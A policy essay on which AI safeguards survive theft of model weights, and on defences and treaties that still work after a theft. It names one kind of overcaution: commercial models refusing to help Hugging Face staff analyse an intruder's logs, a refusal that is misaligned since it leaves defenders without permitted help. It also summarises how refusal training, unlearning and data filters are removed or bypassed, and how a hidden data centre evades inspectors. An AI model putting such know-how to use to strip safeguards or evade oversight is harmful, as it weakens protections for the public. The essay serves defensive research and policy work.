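In tamper-resistant training, a developer prepares a model for attack, for example by imitating an attacker's retraining and adjusting the weights until the model stays safe afterwards. The inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even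 thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Safeguards this easy to remove hardly slow down a state. They might matter more if the thief's copy leaked to less skilled people, but one capable person could remove them and share the altered model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most durable results so far come from removing dangerous text before training, so that the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. They flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the total. The strictest version dropped every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last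 part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

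This is good evidence that the safeguard holds against an attacker with a small budget. The attack used about 1,800 times fewer tokens than the original training, which used 550 billion, and took roughly 17 hours on two chips. A state with a stolen model and thousands of chips could continue the attack for much longer. The models were also weak by current standards, and the researchers used multiple-choice tests of knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability.

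A thief can also get round the filter without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information as text. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence in the study survived further training combined with supplied text. Supplying documents can therefore fill some of the gap, although a thief with the right documents already has the information. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same holds for large models. If it does, a filtered model with a search engine would still be a poorer assistant than one that had learned the subject.

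Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology intact. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was 1/30. To restore medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much text for the token-filtered model as for one that had gone through the unlearning method RMU. The token-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, which answers a common worry that a model has to know a subject to recognise and refuse it.

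It is unclear whether these results carry over to the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the forbidden subject more as models grew, but that larger models needed proportionally less retraining to recover. At a larger scale, Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of a filter, which developers rarely publish, matter a great deal.

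The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering is hard to apply to cybersecurity because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge, and the owner wants a model that writes good code.

The owner must decide before training begins whether to filter dangerous text out of the data, since adding a filter later means training again from scratch. Filtering also removes some useful text, so the owner may be increasingly tempted to loosen the filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) suggests that developers with enough computing power may do better without filters that remove low-quality text. Filters for dangerous text have a different purpose, but a company that has stopped filtering for quality may be less willing to put up with them.

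O'Brien and colleagues suggest a design that could replace the Fable and Mythos arrangement in biology. The owner trains one model without the dangerous knowledge and keeps that knowledge in a separate database that only trusted customers' sessions can access. A thief who copied the weights would get a model without the dangerous knowledge. The owner would have to guard the database as carefully as the weights, and trusted customers might get a worse assistant than Mythos. For a planner worried about an unnoticed theft, this is probably a better use of money than another layer of unlearning.

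None of these methods protects the lead itself. Owners want their models to be good at AI research, so they don't filter out that skill, and anyone who steals the model gets it too.

### Hardware locks and identifying marks

Weights that run only on approved chips could protect the lead as well as prevent misuse. In the simplest version, the owner encrypts the stored weights, and only a protected area inside certain chips can decrypt them. A thief who copied the file would be unable to use it.

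Hardware protection for model weights is not ready for this purpose. *AI Security Priorities* ranks ten areas of work by importance, on the advice of experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing, which protects weights and other data inside secure hardware while they are in use, is fourth. A tamper-proof module to hold the weights is eighth, and engineers still have to design and build it. Casper and colleagues are doubtful about hardware locks for models that a developer gives away, because the special equipment would be a burden for users. This objection is weaker for an owner that runs its model in its own data centres, because fewer users would bear that burden, though refitting the data centres would take time and money.

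Once the lock is broken, it gives no protection. The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a thief who obtains the keys, recruits someone who can approve chips or finds a flaw in the chip's protected area ends up with an unencrypted copy. The lock also does not protect models that a rival copied before the owner installed it.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a model without decrypting its weights. Current systems handle models with tens of millions of weights, but even the small research models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. The owner could instead split a model between machines so that no single theft yields all of it. However, attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and traffic between the machines slows every answer.

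An identifying mark in a model's weights does not stop anyone from using a copy, but it may help the owner recognise one. Some marks are hidden responses, like the passphrase test described earlier, and others are faint patterns in the weights themselves. Researchers have also built statistical tests of whether two models have separate origins. Casper and colleagues report that designers still struggle to make marks both hard to notice and hard to remove. Checking for a mark also requires access to the suspect model or its answers.

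### Checks outside the model

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. This screening works equally well whether the customer's plan came from Fable, a stolen copy of it or a textbook. It offers no protection when a supplier skips it, and a state with its own laboratories may not need to buy DNA.

### Sharing safety methods

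So far, every safeguard has been one the owner imposes on the thief, but the owner can also make it easier for a thief to be careful. If methods for aligning and monitoring models are public and cheap, a rival can apply them to its copy even if the owner doesn't know the copy exists. Publishing these methods passes the check for reliance on the lead, because it works at least as well if a rival has caught up.

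Some safety methods are more useful than others to a rival that holds a copied model. The rival cannot filter the training data of a finished model, but it could use a published filter for its next one. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, data and models, and their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which any serious laboratory could manage. Monitoring tools, tests for deception and repairs to a model's training would help the rival with the copy immediately. Hossain and colleagues describe defences that work during or after further training, and note that these depend on whoever controls that training. A thief controls any further training of a stolen copy, so these defences would depend on the thief.

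A thief might not bother to use shared safeguards. It probably would not restore refusals about weapons, since it may have removed them on purpose. But a government using thousands of stolen copies for its own research has reason to avoid a model that lies to it, sabotages its code or escapes its control. Sharing is therefore most promising for safeguards against dangers that threaten the thief as well as everyone else.

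The computing a safeguard uses also matters, because a rival in a hurry may skip one that slows it down. Over a 90-day pause, a safeguard that uses 1% of the rival's computing would delay it by less than a day, while one that uses 20% would delay it by up to 18 days. I know of no evidence on whether thieves would skip slow safeguards, and the racing models described earlier support both possibilities.

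Another objection is that some safety methods also make a model more capable. Developers teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests in the same stage of training, and a model that follows instructions better is more useful for work. Reliable monitoring could let a rival leave its copies working unattended for longer. If a published method raised a rival's speed from 53% to 60% of the leader's, the leader would lose about six more days of its lead over a 90-day pause. That loss may be worth accepting for a method that makes a disaster much less likely, but not for a minor improvement.

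Even a classifier that filters out dangerous text could be used to collect it. Researchers already deal with this kind of risk by publishing methods and withholding the most hazardous material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, for instance, released no hazardous data and no new models. A model's owner could likewise publish its tests for deception early, hold back methods that mainly speed up research, and have someone outside the product team decide the doubtful cases.

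### The safeguards compared

The table assumes that the thief is a capable state with an ordinary, unlocked copy, except in the row on hardware locks.

| Safeguard | Protection left after a theft | Cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, customer checks and monitoring on servers | None against the thief, unchanged against everyone else | Blocks some harmless requests; 5.1 points on one test of Fable 5.1 | Certain, since the thief does not run them |
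| Refusal training | Very little; removal can cost under $200 | Low, and part of normal training | Strong, from many open-weight models |
| Unlearning | Little; retraining or compression can restore the knowledge | Some loss of neighbouring knowledge | Strong that older methods fail, thin on newer ones |
| Tamper-resistant training | Little; several hundred steps in outside tests | Often a loss of general ability | Good, but mostly from small models |
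| Filtering the training data | Substantial for broad fields such as biology, doubtful for hacking; supplied text gets round it | Under 1% of training compute in one study, plus some lost text; impossible to add later | Promising in small models, with one reported failure in a larger one |
| Weights locked to approved chips | Nearly complete if the thief has only the locked file, none once it has an unlocked one | High; new hardware and refitted data centres | Mostly designs and expert opinion |
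| Identifying marks | None, but may help prove the theft | Low | Mixed; marks can be hard to keep both hidden and durable |
| Screening of DNA orders | Unchanged, but a state may not need to order | Falls on suppliers and their customers | Does not depend on the model; coverage is the weak point |
| Published safety methods | Depends on whether the thief wants them | May also speed up rivals | No direct evidence about thieves |

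## Preparing defences that do not need a head start

A thief can strip most safeguards out of a stolen model, so the damage the model can do depends largely on how well its targets are protected. Some protections work equally well no matter who has the model, but others work only if defenders use a new model before attackers do, so an unnoticed theft can defeat them.

### Favouring technologies that protect

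In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed investing heavily in technologies that protect people more than they threaten them, instead of slowing all technology down. He called the idea d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. A face mask factory clearly protects people and a missile clearly threatens them, but an AI model that finds software flaws could help either attackers or defenders.

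Researchers who study societal resilience have a similar aim, but they assume that some attacks will succeed and look for ways to limit the damage and recover. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup within a day loses much less in a cyberattack than one that cannot.

Neither idea shows which defences need a head start, but a planner can find out with the line-by-line check described earlier.

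### Defences that work whoever has the model

Many of the worst software flaws are memory errors. In older programming languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program write data outside the space reserved for it, which an attacker can use to run commands on the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 flaws that Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard lists as found by its models and entered in the standard public catalogue are memory errors. The share among all software flaws is probably lower, because memory errors often cause crashes, which makes them easy for a model to confirm.

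Memory safety would not have prevented one of the most serious flaws on the list, which was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Attackers could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Formal verification can prevent mistakes like this. Developers write down exactly what the code must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does this for every possible input. A certificate check with such a proof would reject a forgery however good the attacker's AI was. But the proof covers only the requirements the developers wrote down, and they can leave one out.

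In biology, laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage or in samples from air travellers. This can reveal an outbreak regardless of which AI model helped design the pathogen. Respirators and air filters protect against airborne germs, including ones nobody has seen before.

All these defences take time to put in place, and an attacker may strike first. Rewriting a large old program can take years and introduce new mistakes, so planners should probably start with the parts that handle data from strangers. But the finished parts are just as useful after an unnoticed theft, so planners can start the work without estimating their lead.

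### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest example of a defensive head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

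The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic based the project's head start on its estimate that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

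The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched, so the true delay is probably longer.

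By 2 November, Anthropic had collected 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of them real. The company had reported 5,087 flaws, some without outside review, to 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. These patches are fixes that maintainers have released, but many users may not have installed them.

Critics consider this a poor result. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders could not check the data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 of them since September, while total findings grew by nearly 12,000. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected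 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the rest.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw in its own software, the repair doesn't appear in the ledger. This is a fair point, and the Mozilla figure suggests that firms fix their own code much more quickly. But nobody outside the project can tell how much more quickly, and the open-source figures are still worrying.

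Anthropic has since tried to make repairs easier. Its scanning service, launched in October, sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to check whether the flaw is real.

### If a rival had copied Mythos Preview

If a state had secretly copied the model in late March, when some partners were already using it, that state could have searched the same software for the same flaws. It would also have had less work than the defenders, because an attacker needs only a few usable flaws, while defenders have to check, report and repair thousands.

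Of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, 4,458 had no known patch, and the thief could have found many of them too. The power, water and healthcare suppliers that joined in June had waited eight weeks for access. That wait would have kept the model from criminals, but the thief could have attacked those suppliers during those eight weeks.

There is no public sign that this happened. VulnCheck knows of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers have used, out of 442. That is some evidence against large-scale attacks with a stolen copy. But a careful intelligence service would use new flaws sparingly, and VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody noticed.

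A hedged version of the project would have brought in essential services sooner, paid for more people to write and install fixes, and asked partners to check for past intrusions whenever they repaired a serious flaw. It would also have kept the list of unrepaired flaws on a separate network from the model's weights, because a thief who copied both would not need to search for flaws.

### The PHP flaws

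A much narrower head start nearly failed in public in October 2026. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security team at Calif used AI to build working attacks from two flaws more than a decade old, which became known as PHP2Shell.

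According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of the flaws was a memory error. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. PHP developers do not manage memory themselves, but their websites were still exposed because a memory-safe program depends on the software that runs it, which for PHP is written in C.

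Calif reported the vulnerabilities to the PHP Foundation, and months of confidential work followed. The plan was to give the fixes to the largest web hosts first and to everyone else on 21 October. The day before, the PHP team announced the release time and reserved the right to release the fixes earlier if details became public or there was evidence of attacks. Redmond (2026) quotes the notice in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day before the scheduled release.

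One software supplier, Chainguard, shipped the fixes to its customers early, and its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole details of the flaws or found them independently.

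No wave of mass break-ins followed. Whittaker credits this partly to secrecy, which largely held, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The early access protected websites on the large hosts that had already installed the fixes, but it helped everyone else less. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. Nine days later, many servers were still unpatched.

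The PHP team's rule about an early release was a sensible hedge against a leak that people noticed, but a thief who copied the details and kept quiet would not have triggered it. AI is also making such secrets harder to keep. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release fixes faster.

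### A 120-day example

Suppose that defenders get a new model on day 0 and need 120 days to find, repair and install fixes for the flaws it reveals. They believe their rivals are 180 days behind, so they expect to finish with 60 days to spare. A rival copies the model on day 30. If it can attack at once, it can exploit the last flaw for 90 days before the fix is installed, while the defenders still believe they have 60 days to spare.

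The loss is less than 90 days of full exposure, because the defenders close some flaws along the way. If they work at a steady pace and in no particular order, they have closed a quarter of the flaws by day 30 and half by day 60. The share still open on each day from day 30 to day 120 adds up to 33.8, so the exposure is as bad as leaving every flaw open for about 34 days. The table shows how three measures reduce this exposure.

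| What the defenders do | Days until the last fix, once the rival can attack | Equivalent days with every flaw open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws in any order | 90 | 33.8 |
| Fix the worst flaws first | 90 | 8.4 |
| Keep findings secret, so the rival needs 30 days to search | 60 | 15.0 |
| Finish installing by day 75 | 45 | 13.5 |
| All three | 15 | 0.4 |

The second row shows the effect of repairing the worst flaws first. It measures possible damage rather than the number of flaws, and assumes that a fifth of the flaws account for four-fifths of that damage. The defenders repair that fifth by day 24, before the rival has the model. This is the most effective single measure in the table and probably the cheapest, but it depends on ranking the flaws correctly. The PHP bugs seemed harmless in 2024, so a person or an older model would have ranked them near the bottom. Defenders should rank unrepaired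 flaws again whenever a better model appears.

Keeping the flaws secret gains only the time a rival with the model needs to find them itself. The table assumes 30 days, but a rival with many chips might need far less, and one that also stole the list of findings would need none. Secrecy still keeps the flaws from criminals who don't have the model, but the usual rules limit how long it lasts. By convention, researchers publish the details 90 days after they discover a flaw, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. In the example, publication on day 90 would reveal the last quarter of the flaws to everyone, with 30 days of repairs still to go. The deadline should stay because it puts pressure on slow suppliers, but researchers could extend it for those who are plainly working on a fix.

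**Installation.** Of the three measures, only faster installation also helps against attackers who study a patch to work out what it repairs. Automatic updates help most, followed by an up-to-date list of the software an organisation runs, which many PHP operators lacked. However, a hurried patch can break something or leave the hole partly open. In November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, including an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

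The 120-day figure is optimistic for open-source software, since many of the Glasswing flaws were still unpatched after seven months. Some organisations will never finish patching, and for them Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on patches arriving in time, such as strict default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough activity logs.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

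Restricting an AI model delays attackers, but it also delays every defender without early access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these delays using a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states, can steal an AI model, copy its abilities through distillation or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for a public release. Ordinary defenders are the many small organisations and volunteer maintainers without early access.

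Each group gets an equivalent model at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 13 months) and 0.70 for ordinary defenders (about 17 months). After a year of restriction, 61% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would have an equivalent. Publishing the model would therefore help the defenders more than the sophisticated attackers, if it is equally useful to both groups. But it would also give the model to nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have no equivalent, and that can easily outweigh the benefit.

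Commey also calculates the chance that a defensive head start works, meaning that the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent and before the developer publishes the model. If the defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the developer publishes after τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If completion times are exponentially distributed, with rate μ for defenders and λ for attackers, defenders with no head start finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ). If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, that probability is 11%. A year's head start raises it to 46%.

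Applying the formula to the 120-day example, with 120 and 180 days as averages and publication on day 180, gives a 55% chance of success. The defenders' plan treated both numbers as fixed, which made success look certain. In Commey's model, theft is another way for attackers to get an equivalent, and the rates of separate routes add. A theft route that takes a year on average lowers the chance of success to 48%. Cutting the average deployment time to 75 days then raises it to 60%, so in this example faster deployment more than makes up for the added risk of theft.

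If a state already has a copy of a model, restricting access no longer holds that state back but still holds back defenders. Commey concludes that restriction is then justified only if the misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what the defenders lose. Because a theft can go unnoticed, the planner cannot be sure whether a state has a copy. The more likely a theft seems, the stronger the argument for giving more defenders access. A developer can do this without publishing the weights, by giving thousands of organisations access to a hosted model while still keeping out most opportunistic attackers.

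Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders in an emergency. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack code. Staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on the company's own machines. Hospitals and power companies would benefit from having such a model ready before an emergency.

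Commey does not claim to show which policy is best. The inputs are assumptions, and the analysis leaves out faulty fixes and leaks by the chosen defenders. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44%, a defensive head start in 31%, keeping the AI model restricted in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. With wider ranges for the inputs, permanent restriction was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards. The analysis is mainly useful for identifying what planners should measure, above all how long defenders take to turn access into protection. The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, announced in July to pass flaws found by AI to the organisations that must repair them, could collect such figures, but the announcement included none.

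### Where defence may not keep up

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are pessimistic about investing in defence, or "defensive acceleration", because some technologies, including those used for biological weapons, look much easier to weaponise than to defend against. They expect governments that regulate lightly to allow the open release of highly capable models, which would make such weapons easier to develop. They would rather build the means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development.

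The difference between software and biology supports preparing defences that do not need a head start. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, and a supplier can send it to millions of machines in a day. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Defenders with a 180-day lead could not prepare a vaccine in advance, because they would not know which pathogen an attacker would choose. Monitoring helps only after people have fallen ill or started to shed the pathogen.

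This is a strong argument against relying on a head start in biology, but a weaker one against defence in general. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment do not depend on knowing the pathogen, so a country can buy them before any attack. They do little against a germ that spreads through food or attacks crops, and respirators only help if people wear them. But slowing the spread gives doctors and vaccine makers more time, and fewer people die in the meantime.

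An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which is in a stolen model file. A state might hesitate to release a contagious disease that could infect its own people, but that would not restrain a terrorist group that got the model from the state, or prevent an accident in the state's laboratory.

Halting development would prevent more dangerous models, but people would still need protection from any copies of existing models that rivals already had.

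The pessimists have a weaker case in cybersecurity, because software makers can search their own code before release and remove flaws that a thief with the same model could otherwise find. Many Glasswing partners already search their code this way with Mythos Preview. Still, finding possible attacks often takes fewer resources than testing every patch, as Commey notes, and old software that nobody maintains may stay vulnerable indefinitely.

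In cybersecurity, it therefore makes sense to put a lot of effort into repairing flaws and installing the fixes, because even a late fix removes a vulnerability. In biology, a late response can lead to many deaths, so planners should put general protection in place early and keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A developer that has left this knowledge in its model should not rely on a period of exclusive use to make up for it.

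## Designing agreements that can be verified despite a stolen copy

Good defences limit the harm a stolen model can do, but they do not stop the rival that stole it from using it to build a better one. The owner cannot prevent this alone because it does not control the rival's chips. The two could, however, agree to limit their work, provided each can check that the other complies.

An agreement like this could work without a lead because, like the synchronised pause described earlier, it limits what each side does, whatever models that side has. But a rival willing to steal a model may also be willing to break a promise, so the agreement needs verification, meaning checks that do not rely on trust. Most of the checks experts have proposed would detect a country building a new model but not one running a stolen model.

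### The available checks

Nearly all verification proposals start with chips, because a country can hide a file much more easily than a data center, which gives off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals and divides verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden existing ones, and making sure supervised chips do nothing forbidden.

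New chips are the easiest to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few factories could record every AI chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to follow, but the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

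Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can work at the site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is a precedent. It has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator can switch them off, because confirming that a machine is off is much easier than confirming what it is calculating.

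Inspectors also have ways to tell training from inference. Training needs far more traffic between chips, so a data centre with slow cables can run models but can hardly train them. Operators can also declare each job they run, and inspectors can rerun a sample of those jobs to see whether they get the same results.

Checking how people use a finished model requires examining their questions and the model's answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes classifiers that would scan this text and flag forbidden research, much as AI companies already screen their own services for misuse.

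The remaining sources of evidence are informants and spies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests this as a model for rewarding people who report secret AI projects, and proposes offering asylum to them and their families. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, financial records and interviews.

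### How a stolen model gets past the checks

Suppose a rival copied the leading country's best model in March without being detected, and in June the two countries sign an agreement that bans large training runs. The rival can comply fully with the ban because its model is already trained. Before the inspectors arrive, it moves a small part of its chips to an unregistered building, where it can run the model because inference does not need fast cables.

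Inspectors who read the queries sent to the model at the leader's data centres may correctly find nothing wrong there, but they can't see how a stolen copy is used elsewhere. Monitoring every use of a model works only if its weights are in a few known places. A leader that doesn't know about the theft may honestly give inspectors a list that omits the stolen copy's location.

The copies at the unregistered building look for better ways to train models. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. If the agreement later collapses, the rival can train its next model with everything its copies have learned, while the leader will have made no such progress because it kept to the agreement.

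The need for large tests limits the rival's secret research. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and testing them at full size takes many more chips, which are harder to hide. The rival could try to run these tests on its registered chips, but inspectors who review the code of every big training run might notice an unpublished method.

### How small a site can stay hidden

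In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how large a secret data centre has to be before others can expect to find it. If the owner does not hide it, satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. Its large cooling towers or chillers stand out because a building of only 2,000 square metres does not normally need them. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. If a state conceals its data centre, others cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

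These numbers are rough. The lower one depends on a single public study, in which a computer program sorting satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they have not examined concealment in depth.

The number of copies such a site could run depends on the model's size. Scher and colleagues say that current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that 16 H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen chips can therefore hold one copy, with some memory left for running it, and 10,000 chips can hold 625 copies.

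Each loaded copy can work on several tasks at once. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, or two trillion for this model. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. If it reaches a tenth of that in practice, it produces about 49 tokens a second, roughly enough for one AI worker writing much faster than a person reads. The table assumes one worker per chip.

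| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Loaded copies | Simultaneous workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like a hospital's | 62 | About 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Far too much cooling for the building | 625 | About 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site, difficult to hide | 6,250 | About 100,000 |

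Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers between them. A site at the limit of satellite detection could run twice as many AI workers, day and night. The comparison overstates the site's output because the workers would also need chips for their experiments. A model with five trillion weights would cut the number of workers to a fifth, though a more efficient design could raise it.

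Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. If this also holds for much larger differences, which is uncertain, a rival's hidden site with 10,000 chips would progress at about a tenth of the speed of a laboratory with a million, and a site with 100,000 at just under a third. Over a two-year halt, the rival would gain a little over two months of progress from the smaller site and more than seven from the larger. In the earlier example, where only the leader paused for two years, the thief gained about a year.

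Imperfect checks are therefore worth having, and better detection of sites between 10,000 and 100,000 chips would be worth a lot.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written one of the most detailed proposals available. It is a full draft treaty, with commentary, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

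The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Signatories may retrain existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP. The draft also bans research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train.

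Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to a registered site. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. The 16-chip limit matches the limits on training, since 16 H100s would realistically take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A country that suspects another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Penalties would range from sanctions to disrupting the offender's AI development.

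Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. They accept this because they think the race to superintelligence is far more dangerous, and because they expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months before a Chinese company catches up. This counts in the plan's favour in the check for hidden reliance on the lead, because a theft cannot take away an advantage that the United States has already agreed not to use.

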